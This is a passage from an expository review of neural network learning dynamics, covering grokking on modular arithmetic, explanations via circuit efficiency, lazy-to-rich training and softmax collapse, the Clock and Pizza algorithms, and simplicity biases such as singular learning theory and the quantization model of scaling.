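Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered the effect in a two-layer transformer of about 400,000 weights and described it in *Grokking*. They trained the network on part of the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. With half of the division table, the network fitted the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. The test loss was rising until about step 100,000, which suggests that the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers.

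The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the network had to work out the result of two successive shuffles of five objects. When the training set held 25 to 30% of all possible pairs of shuffles, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the typical wait for generalisation by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples did not grow. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

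Power and colleagues also tried many changes to the training method. The most effective was weight decay, which penalises large weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With it, the network needed less than half as many examples to generalise as it did with most of the alternatives. But the network in the million-step run grokked without weight decay, so it cannot be essential to grokking.

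### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues could look inside the delay because they knew that their transformer would end up adding by rotation at five frequencies. They went back to earlier stages of training, wrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves in a and b, and measured how much the network relied on those five frequencies. They used two losses:

- The restricted loss keeps only the average score and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to answer by itself.
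- The excluded loss removes the five frequencies, keeps everything else, and uses only the training examples. A memorised table is spread over all the frequencies, so this loss stays low while the network answers from memory. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

Nanda and colleagues found three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
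| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit was therefore largely in place before the test loss fell, but until cleanup the memorised table still added misleading scores on unseen pairs. The total size of the weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, as expected if weight decay was removing the table. The steady change in the first two losses is evidence against an early suggestion by Millidge that training wanders at random among equally good solutions until it reaches a general one.

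A network without attention, which He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, showed a different order of events. Its test loss began to fall while the total size of its weights was still growing, although weight decay was already weakening the minor frequencies in each neuron. The team also found that a network that had only memorised could answer the mirror images of its training pairs, such as 9 + 5 after training on 5 + 9. About three quarters of the test pairs have a mirror image in a training set of this size, so a large part of the test accuracy can come from symmetry alone.

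### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to the cost of each solution in weights. The networks in these experiments use the cross-entropy loss. Softmax turns the output scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. If m is the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others combined, the loss for that example is

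log(1 + e^(−m))

Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its loss by widening the margin between the right answer's score and the others, which usually means increasing its weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If a network contains a memorised table and a more efficient general circuit, it can keep the same margins with smaller weights by strengthening the circuit and weakening the table.

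On this account, grokking requires three conditions. The general circuit must work on unseen examples while the memorised table does not, it must be more efficient than the table, and it must take longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each was used. The test loss fell after a delay when all three conditions held. It never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

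The simulation doesn't explain why a real circuit is slow to learn, because the researchers built the slowness in. They made the strength of each table a product of two numbers, and for the general table they started one of them very small. This causes the same slow start as in the network uvx near its saddle point. Real circuits may be slow for a similar reason, since waves in the first layer are of little use until later layers can combine them.

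The theory's best evidence comes from changing the size of the training set. Suppose a memorised table takes one unit of weight per example, while the general circuit takes 1,000 units however many examples there are. The circuit then takes less weight than the table only when there are more than 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. The real amounts are unlikely to be so simple, but the argument requires only that the table's weight grows with each example and the circuit's does not.

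Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this theory and confirmed both. The first, which they call "ungrokking", is that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a set well below the critical size. This should happen even if the smaller set contains only examples from the original one, so that nothing in the data contradicts what the network has learned. The second, "semi-grokking", is that a network trained on a set near the critical size may keep a mixture of the memorising and generalising solutions. In one such case, test accuracy rose late and stopped at 83%.

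The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, which affects only how long the switch takes. It may also exceed the number of examples that exist. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. Perhaps the general circuit for that operation needs larger weights than memorising everything, though a longer run might have succeeded.

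This account does not easily explain why some networks grok without weight decay, because it does not identify what else would lead training to favour efficient circuits.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer a second explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They propose that a network first fits the training examples in the lazy regime, where it hardly changes its initial features, and only later learns features that generalise. They expect a delay if the initial features suit the task badly, training starts in the lazy regime, and the dataset is of intermediate size. With too few examples the network cannot generalise, and with very many the test loss closely follows the training loss. Lyu and colleagues developed a similar two-phase account.

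The best test is to move the network out of the lazy regime before training. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of training, lists several ways, such as starting with smaller weights, scaling up the targets or scaling down the network's output. Kumar and colleagues found that such changes removed the delay in various settings. *Position* therefore treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation.

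*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) plots the training and test losses against the overall size of the weights. As the weights get larger, the training loss typically falls and then stays low, forming an L, while the test loss falls and then rises again, forming a U. A network with very large weights can therefore fit the training examples while its test loss is high, and it generalises only after its weights have shrunk to the size where the test loss is lowest.

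The strict form of the lazy account implies that the features stay almost unchanged while the network memorises. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found that they had already changed by that stage. The network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs and learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. After training, most neurons had input and output weights that followed waves of a single frequency. The phase, or starting angle, of a neuron's output wave was close to the sum of the phases of its two input waves.

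Swaroop extracted only the frequency and the three phases from each neuron, then built a new network from perfect waves with those values. He did this when the original network first got 99% of its training examples right, and again at the end of training. He also trained networks on data with some wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Wrong labels in training | Original, after memorising | Rebuilt, after memorising | Original, at the end | Rebuilt, at the end |
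|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The networks in the last row never grokked, yet their weights contained enough information to rebuild a network that was 95.8% accurate. Rebuilding from random weights in the same way gave only chance accuracy, so the information came from training.

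However, this doesn't mean that the original networks could already add. The rebuilding supplied perfect waves of equal size and removed all the biases. When Swaroop kept the networks' learned sizes and biases, accuracy after memorisation was only 37 to 63%. The method also depends on knowing the right form of the solution. Networks that used tanh, a different nonlinear function, reached 99.6% accuracy, but their rebuilt versions got less than 1% right. The experiment does show that the phases began to line up during memorisation. The restricted loss could miss this because it measures how well the waves produce correct answers, not whether their phases match.

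Feature learning and memorisation can therefore overlap. The lazy account still holds in a looser form, in which the features change slowly at first and only later determine the network's answers.

### Rounding errors can stop learning

Some failures to grok come from the way computers store numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. The standard calculation of the cross-entropy loss adds e^(−m) to 1, so once the margin m exceeds about 16.6, the computed loss is exactly zero. The gradient for the right answer's score also becomes zero, but the gradients for the wrong answers' scores do not.

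In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and colleagues argue that without weight decay, a network keeps increasing its scores after it has memorised the examples, until rounding stops it from learning anything more. They call this softmax collapse. When they replaced softmax with a numerically stable alternative, networks grokked on several common tasks without any regularisation and without the usual rapid decrease in the weights. So grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

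This is hard to reconcile with the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks never grokked without regularisation. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit format. In that format, collapse begins only at a margin of 36.7, so the 32-bit limit cannot explain why the networks failed to grok. They may have reached the 64-bit limit, or may have needed more time.

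Softmax collapse explains why a network may never generalise, but not why other networks generalise late. Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss calculation so that it never adds the small number to 1. Networks trained on addition modulo 31 with weight decay still grokked, and did so sooner than with the standard calculation in all five runs. Their average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% for the standard calculation.

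The same fix undermines an explanation that Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022. They observed sudden spikes in the training loss, which they named slingshots, at the same time as jumps in test accuracy, and suggested that the spikes help the network generalise. Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. After a collapse, the gradients shrink almost to zero, and so does this average. When a few examples slip back below the limit, their gradients return, and dividing them by the tiny average produces a huge step.

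The fix removed the spikes. In training on a²+b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the network with the fix reached 85%. Spikes can help in one setting, where there is no weight decay and the network rescales its internal values before the output layer, because they make the weights larger, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

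### Removing the delay by changing the network

If a network can memorise easily only because its design is so flexible, a more restrictive design might generalise from the start. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested two restrictions on transformers learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. The first forces the vector (list of numbers) representing each token to have length 1 throughout the network, and limits the size of the output scores. The network can then carry information only in the vector's direction, like the angle of a clock hand.

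At the lower of two learning rates, standard transformers took an average of 54,160 epochs to generalise. The restricted ones took 2,480 without weight decay, and their training and test accuracy rose together. They still used waves to add, since keeping only five frequencies preserved more than 99% of their accuracy. Limiting only the output scores did not remove the delay, which is further evidence that softmax collapse does not cause it.

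The second restriction makes attention weight all tokens equally, so the network cannot distinguish 5 + 9 from 9 + 5 by attending to them differently. This also removed the delay in all ten runs with standard transformers. But it is unlikely to work everywhere, because the network of He and colleagues still grokked even though it first adds the representations of its two inputs, so its output doesn't depend on their order either.

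Yildirim also tried the first restriction on the task of combining shuffles, where order matters and known solutions do not use a simple circle. Standard transformers generalised in eight of ten runs. The restricted ones fitted all the training examples, but none generalised within 100,000 epochs. The restriction evidently speeds up learning only when it suits the task. It may make memorisation harder or make the circular solution easier to find, and these experiments do not show which. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, either would remove the delay, because the delay occurs only if the memorised table forms first.

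### Grokking without neural networks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence in non-neural models* that kernel-based models, which have no neural layers and do not use gradient descent, can also grok modular arithmetic. So neither is necessary for the delay. These models still learn features, which fits the second explanation. They learn them from a table called the average gradient outer product, which records how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction of the input. According to Swaroop, the wave-based algorithm arises in these models as well.

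In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which does not learn features. They also induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

A model with two weights can illustrate how this delay arises. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is always x₁, and the only training example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10. Gradient descent brings w₁ within 1% of the right value in about 44 steps. The training loss doesn't depend on w₂, because x₂ = 0, so only weight decay can reduce w₂. If weight decay shrinks w₂ by 0.01% per step, the error on a test input with x₁ = x₂ = 1 takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 0.1. Without weight decay, the test error never falls. Starting w₂ at 0.1 or adding a training example with nonzero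 x₂ removes the delay.

The wait in this example is the logarithm of the factor by which w₂ has to shrink, divided by the rate of shrinkage. Yildirim cites a bound of the same form by Truong and colleagues (2026) for networks trained with regularisation. The bound depends on the ratio of the squared size of the weights after memorisation to their squared size after generalisation.

The two-weight model also shows that delayed generalisation need not involve an algorithm. Its test error shrinks smoothly, but if only answers within 0.1 of the correct value counted as right, it would appear to jump suddenly from failure to success. In the transformers, by contrast, a circuit that did not exist at the start grows during the delay.

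### How the explanations fit together

The accounts based on weight size and on feature learning are largely compatible. Once a network has fitted its training examples, it can still move through the many settings of the weights that fit them equally well. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a quick approach to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift through these settings towards the solution that feature learning produces. Yildirim cites a proof by Musat (2026) that, with weight decay, this drift approximately minimises the size of the weights. The feature-learning account describes where the network starts and how its representation changes, while the weight-size account explains why the drift leads to a general circuit and predicts what happens when the dataset shrinks. Softmax collapse can halt the drift.

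It is less clear what drives the drift without weight decay. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so its gradient keeps changing the weights, and these changes may also favour general circuits. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight size often correlates with grokking but that its causal role remains unclear. Prieto and colleagues' experiments justify that caution, as does He and colleagues' network, whose weights grew as generalisation began.

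### Is grokking peculiar to small datasets?

A long delay usually requires a dataset small enough to memorise but large enough that training eventually favours the general solution over memorisation. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the training and test losses fell together. If every training step uses new examples, as in the experiments on sparse parity, learning can still be sudden, but no gap opens between training and test accuracy.

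Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu and colleagues induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Kumar and colleagues report that the move from lazy training to feature learning can control it on images of handwritten digits. These results suggest that the delay depends more on the training conditions than on the subject matter. They don't establish how often it occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers chose conditions that would produce it.

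Language model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, is a much less favourable setting for grokking because the model sees most passages only once or a few times. When text is new to the model, the training loss is in effect a test loss, so a sharp improvement in it is not grokking. A delay between memorising and generalising could still occur for facts or formats that recur thousands of times, and its timing could differ for each. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to show that the model could reproduce the repeated examples long before it could handle new cases of the same kind. Such a change would barely affect the average loss over all the text.

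## Why does training pick one solution among many that fit the data?

Networks trained on the same examples can learn different algorithms that are all perfectly accurate. Which one a small network learns depends heavily on which parts of a solution start to grow first. Researchers have also proposed more general explanations, in which training favours wide margins, large regions of weight space or simple programs. These explanations account better for why some solutions have an advantage than for how gradient descent reaches them.

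### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to treat all positions alike. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer then used the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles, while the one with fixed attention used a method they named the Pizza algorithm.

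The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. The table shows where this midpoint lies on a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1.

| Numbers | Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 o'clock | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 4 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 4 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 9 and 11 | 8 | 10 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
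| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The directions 4 o'clock and 10 o'clock are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has a different line, so the network only needs to identify the line nearest to the midpoint. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the algorithm its name.

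The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some midpoints are close enough to the centre for small errors to matter. This weakness appears in the scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c, where w is again 2πk/p:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

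Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. He and colleagues studied a network without attention that has almost the same weakness, since its factor, 1 + cos(w(a − b)), is twice the square of that distance.

The two algorithms also use different operations. The Clock needs the products that attention supplies, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Trained networks combine more terms than this.

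Zhong and colleagues checked which algorithm each network used by removing all but one of its circles and comparing its scores with the Pizza and Clock formulas. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, this network was right 32.8% of the time and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it in effect ran several Pizzas in parallel and was right 91.4% of the time, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The ordinary transformer was right every time with three circles.

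The researchers then trained networks that blended ordinary and fixed attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn the Clock, perhaps because extra width helps the neurons more than it helps attention. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

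Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added, so it is unclear how many different algorithms there were.

### Competition between frequencies

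The starting weights also affect which solution training finds. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of waves of every frequency, and training usually leaves only one. For a two-layer network, He and colleagues proved that the frequency that starts with the largest amplitude and the best-aligned phases in each neuron grows exponentially faster than the others. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random start determines which frequency dominates.

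Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived a simple version of the equations for small weights. Each frequency in a neuron has three amplitudes, two for the inputs and one for the output, and each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If the phases are aligned and all three amplitudes equal x, then

dx/dt = Cx² − δx

where C is a constant and δ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, this is the equation for the relevant weights in a network that learns a 3-bit parity, apart from the constant. Suppose C = 1 and two frequencies start at 0.10 and 0.08. At time 9.9, the first has reached 10 and the second only 0.38, so a lead of 25% has become a lead of more than 25 to 1. The equation stops being accurate when the weights are no longer small, but by then the outcome is clear.

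With weight decay, a frequency grows only if it starts above δ/C. When δ = 0.09, the frequency that starts at 0.10 grows and the one that starts at 0.08 dies away.

The analysis by He and colleagues describes the weights as waves from the start, so it assumes that waves are the right description. Wang and colleagues wanted to derive the waves from the training data. For each value of a, they recorded which answer goes with each b. For a = 5, every b goes with b + 5, so the record is a shift by five places around the circle. Shifting a wave gives the same wave with a different phase, whereas most other patterns change shape. So, to a first approximation, the gradient acts on each frequency separately, and this follows from the data alone.

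The derivation assumes small starting weights, a two-layer network without attention, and a smooth nonlinear activation function, which excludes ReLUs. It also starts from the complete addition table, though Wang and colleagues estimate the error caused by missing pairs and wrong labels. They tested the theory on networks trained on 80% of the table with 10% of the labels wrong.

| Strength of weight decay | Result |
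|---|---|
| 0 | fits right and wrong labels, gets no unseen pairs right |
| 0.0001 | fits nearly all labels and generalises |
| 0.0005 | generalises and ignores the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | training fails |

With weight decay, most neurons shrank to almost nothing. The few that grew had nearly all their strength in one frequency, as you would expect if there were a threshold. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to XOR, where the patterns that keep their shape under every shift are the parities. They report that the predicted frequencies appeared in experiments.

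These results explain well why each neuron settles on one frequency and why the choice varies with the seed. But the equations do not include attention, so they cannot explain why a transformer learns the Clock algorithm rather than the Pizza.

### Wide margins

Another approach is to study which weights give the lowest loss, regardless of the path training takes. A network's margin is the smallest lead of the right answer's score over any wrong one's, across all the training examples, for weights of a fixed total size. When a network gets every example right and its weights are large, nearly all of its remaining cross-entropy loss comes from the examples with the smallest lead. So if the penalty on large weights is very weak, the network with the lowest total loss has the widest possible margin.

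Morwani and colleagues applied this idea to modular addition in 2023. A short calculation shows why it favours waves of a single frequency. In this calculation, a neuron squares its input and has amplitude x_k at frequency k in both its input and output weights. If the phases are aligned, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to Σ x_k³, while the squared size of its weights is proportional to Σ x_k². With a squared size of 1, the contribution is 1 if one frequency has all of it, but only 0.71 if two frequencies share it equally.

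The margin depends on the worst example, not the average, so one such neuron is not enough. The network needs neurons with different phases and frequencies to even out the leads across examples. This matches the structure He and colleagues observed in their trained network.

He and colleagues point out that the analysis by Morwani and colleagues uses a non-standard penalty, based on the cube of each neuron's size, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the square. A more basic limitation is that the argument identifies the best solution without showing that gradient descent reaches it, and on a non-convex loss it may not. Margins can explain why waves are a good way to add, but not why different networks learn different algorithms.

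### The volume of weight space

According to the volume hypothesis, simple functions take up more of weight space than complicated ones. If so, drawing weights at random until they fit the training examples would usually produce a simple function, and training could find one even if gradient descent had no bias towards simplicity.

A single neuron illustrates the effect. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and outputs yes if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If we draw b, w₁ and w₂ from the same normal distribution, some of the 16 possible functions of two bits are much more likely than others.

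| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer, or one bit copied or reversed | 6 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and similar, where one input pair gets a different answer from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Parity and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

Suppose the training examples give the answers for three of the four possible pairs of input bits, and each answer matches the first bit. Two functions fit these examples, one that always copies the first bit and one that does so except on the unseen pair. Among networks with random weights that fit the examples, 71% always copy the first bit.

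The hypothesis is much harder to test on networks of realistic size, because random weights almost never fit a large set of examples. Furman (2026), in the discussion of his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, agrees that the mapping from weights to functions strongly favours simple functions. He thinks an account based on random weights has a good chance of covering about 80% of the truth. He also suspects, though he calls this controversial, that the preference for simple solutions comes from the shape of the loss rather than the noise in SGD.

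However, gradient descent must differ from random sampling in some cases. No efficient test can distinguish the outputs of a pseudorandom function from random numbers. A large enough network can represent such a function, so a sampler with unlimited time could find it from examples. SGD runs in polynomial time, so it would break cryptography if it could find the function too. Parities are another example. Sampling from all the weights that fit the data would eventually find them, but averaged gradients contain too little information about them.

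The path of training can matter on easier tasks too. Learning one term of a staircase function makes the next easier to find, whereas a sampler's result does not depend on any order of learning. The training method can also affect which solution a network reaches, as in Yu and Morozov's comparison of SGD with a quasi-Newton method. It is therefore reasonable to think volume explains part of the preference for simple functions, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

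### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory gives a precise way to measure volume. Take a solution with loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds L by less than ε. As ε approaches zero, ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights are almost as good as the solution. If the loss is w², the weights with loss below ε lie within √ε of zero, so λ = ½. With d weights and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, λ = d/2. Solutions can have a much smaller λ if some changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. In the two-weight network uvx, for example, the loss stays at zero along the curve uv = 1, so λ at u = v = 1 is ½ instead of 1. Furman calls such solutions degenerate and considers them simple because they do not depend on finely tuned weights.

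The theory describes Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weights at once. After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights an importance proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its average loss per example. Near a solution, only weights with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much, and their volume is about (1/n)^λ. The total importance of that region is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the free energy:

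F = nL + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but a λ 50 higher. Compared with the other solution, its lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.01n, while its greater complexity adds 50 log n.

| Examples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Solution that the learner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | simpler |
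| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simpler |
| 55,000 | 550 | 546 | more accurate |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | more accurate |

The two balance at about 55,000 examples. The change is abrupt because a solution's importance depends exponentially on its free energy. Over the 2,000 examples centred on the balance point, the odds go from thousands to one in favour of the simpler solution to thousands to one against it. A Bayesian learner can therefore change suddenly from one solution to another even though the loss and complexity of each stay the same.

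But networks learn by gradient descent, which does not compare regions by their volume. A 2024 forum post, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, objects that the chance of reaching a solution depends on the path to it as well as on its surroundings. Two craters can have identical bottoms while a long valley leads down into only one of them. The local learning coefficient is the same in both, but gradient descent reaches the crater with the valley from many more starting points. That crater represents a solution whose parts can form one at a time, each reducing the loss. The post argues that networks overwhelmingly find solutions of this kind, and cites leap complexity as support.

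Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who favours the theory, replied that nobody had equated SGD with Bayesian learning for a long time, except in toy models. He and others expect the geometry of the loss to control how circuits develop step by step. They regard the local learning coefficient as the most important measure of that geometry, but not the only one. This is a weaker claim, and it depends on finding the other measures.

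Furman suggests another reason degeneracy might affect gradient descent. If a change to the weights does not alter the function, the gradient in that direction is zero, and it is small near such points. It may therefore be hard for training to leave a degenerate solution. Gradient descent would then favour degenerate solutions, as Bayesian learning does, but through a different mechanism.

That mechanism can also hold training back, as it does near the degenerate saddle points in long chains of weights. A tendency to stay where the loss is flat may help a network keep a simple solution, but it does not ensure that the solution is good.

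### Deep learning as program synthesis

Furman's essay proposes, more ambitiously, that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this search in the 1960s. His learner considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this exactly, and even approximations take exponential time. Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent achieves something similar in a practical amount of time. He uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs.

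The most direct evidence comes from circuits, such as the one for modular addition. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Furman accepts that such clear cases are rare, and adds indirect evidence. For some functions that a deep network can build up in steps, a shallow network needs exponentially more neurons. Networks that generalise from real image labels can also memorise random ones. This is what one would expect if training searches for simple programs, because random labels have no simple program to find. Networks with different architectures also often develop similar internal representations.

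The indirect evidence also fits other hypotheses. Any preference for simple functions would explain the results with random labels. The similar representations offer some support, but Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same addition task learned several different solutions. Furman allows for this by suggesting that networks may converge on a family of related programs. The Clock and the Pizza could belong to one family because both use circles, but most of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied did not use circles.

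Furman also acknowledges two gaps in the hypothesis. One is that nobody has defined what a program is when the weights are continuous. The function a network computes does not determine its program, because a complete lookup table gives the same answers as an algorithm. But if we gradually change the weights from one to the other, there is no obvious point at which the program changes. Furman hopes that degeneracy can help. For example, a neuron that never activates makes a network behave like a smaller one, so networks of the same size can contain programs of different sizes.

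One commenter objected that a network with fixed weights is already a program and that all networks of a given size are equally long, so the hypothesis would really be about simple functions. Furman replied that gradient descent has access only to the particular weights it is adjusting, and two settings that compute the same function can respond differently to training. For example, if the target output of the network uvx for x = 1 is now 2, the slopes of the squared loss with respect to u and v are −2 and −2 at u = v = 1, but −0.2 and −20 at the equivalent setting u = 10, v = 0.1. This is a good reason to distinguish programs from functions, but it does not provide the missing definition.

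The other gap is how gradient descent finds a good program so quickly. Furman conjectures that simpler programs lie along the paths to more complex ones, so training can build a program in stages instead of searching through every possible program. Staircase functions behave this way, but he presents the general claim as speculation. Gradient descent usually failed in the TerpreT experiments, where it searched for programs directly, so the explanation would have to involve how neural networks represent programs.

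It would also have to explain why training cannot find some short programs. The parity of 25 chosen bits out of 50 takes only a line of code, yet averaged gradients cannot find it in any practical number of steps. Pseudorandom functions can have short programs too. Furman accepts both examples as evidence that SGD differs from Solomonoff's learner. The number of useful steps in which a program can be built may therefore matter more than its length.

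Other commenters questioned the idea of simplicity itself. The length of a program depends on the language, and almost any function has a short program in some language. Even if networks prefer simple functions, this helps only if real tasks have simple solutions, which is a fact about the world that a theory of training cannot explain. A universal preference for simplicity is also hard to reconcile with the large effects of architecture and of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. The commenter who raised this point suggested, as a partial answer, that the choice of language matters more when the dataset is small.

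## How do the training data decide what is learned and when?

Networks generally learn common subtasks before rare ones, and changing the inputs can make a very hard task, such as parity, easy. The order of the examples and how often they are repeated also matter. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks whose data researchers control completely. Tracing a particular circuit back to the individual examples that gave rise to it is much harder.

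### Many small steps make a smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow or train for longer, although some of their abilities appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many sharp steps. They assume that a prediction task consists of many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful skills first. The share of examples that require the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

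p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

With α = 0.4, the most common skill is needed for 32% of examples and the hundredth most common for 0.05%. So even if a network learns the hundredth skill as suddenly as the first, its average loss hardly changes.

Suppose that examples have a loss of b if the network lacks the skill they require, and a if it has the skill. After the network has learned n skills, its average loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the total frequency of the remaining skills. That total is close to an integral:

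L_n − a ∝ ∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−α)/α

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights, so a network with N weights can learn a number of skills proportional to N, and its excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples of it, τ. A dataset of D examples is then enough to learn the skills with D · p_k ≥ τ. The number of these skills grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). It falls with the same exponent in the number of training steps if a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn.

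| Skills learned (α = 0.4) | Data needed, compared with one skill | Excess loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 25 times | 31% |
| 100 | 630 times | 13% |
| 1,000 | 16,000 times | 5% |

Going from 100 skills to 1,000 takes ten times as many weights but 25 times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on a set of 500 sparse parities. Each input had 100 ordinary bits, plus 500 control bits of which exactly one was switched on. That control bit determined which three ordinary bits the network had to use. The frequencies of the 500 parities followed the power law with α = 0.4. The network, which had one hidden layer of ReLUs, learned the parities roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. It learned each one abruptly after a plateau, but the average loss fell smoothly.

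The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the model predicts an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Learning time grew as p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1), so rare parities took less time to learn than expected. Correcting for this raises the prediction only to 0.35. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the formula assumes infinitely many skills, whereas the experiment had only 500 parities, so the loss could fall to zero.

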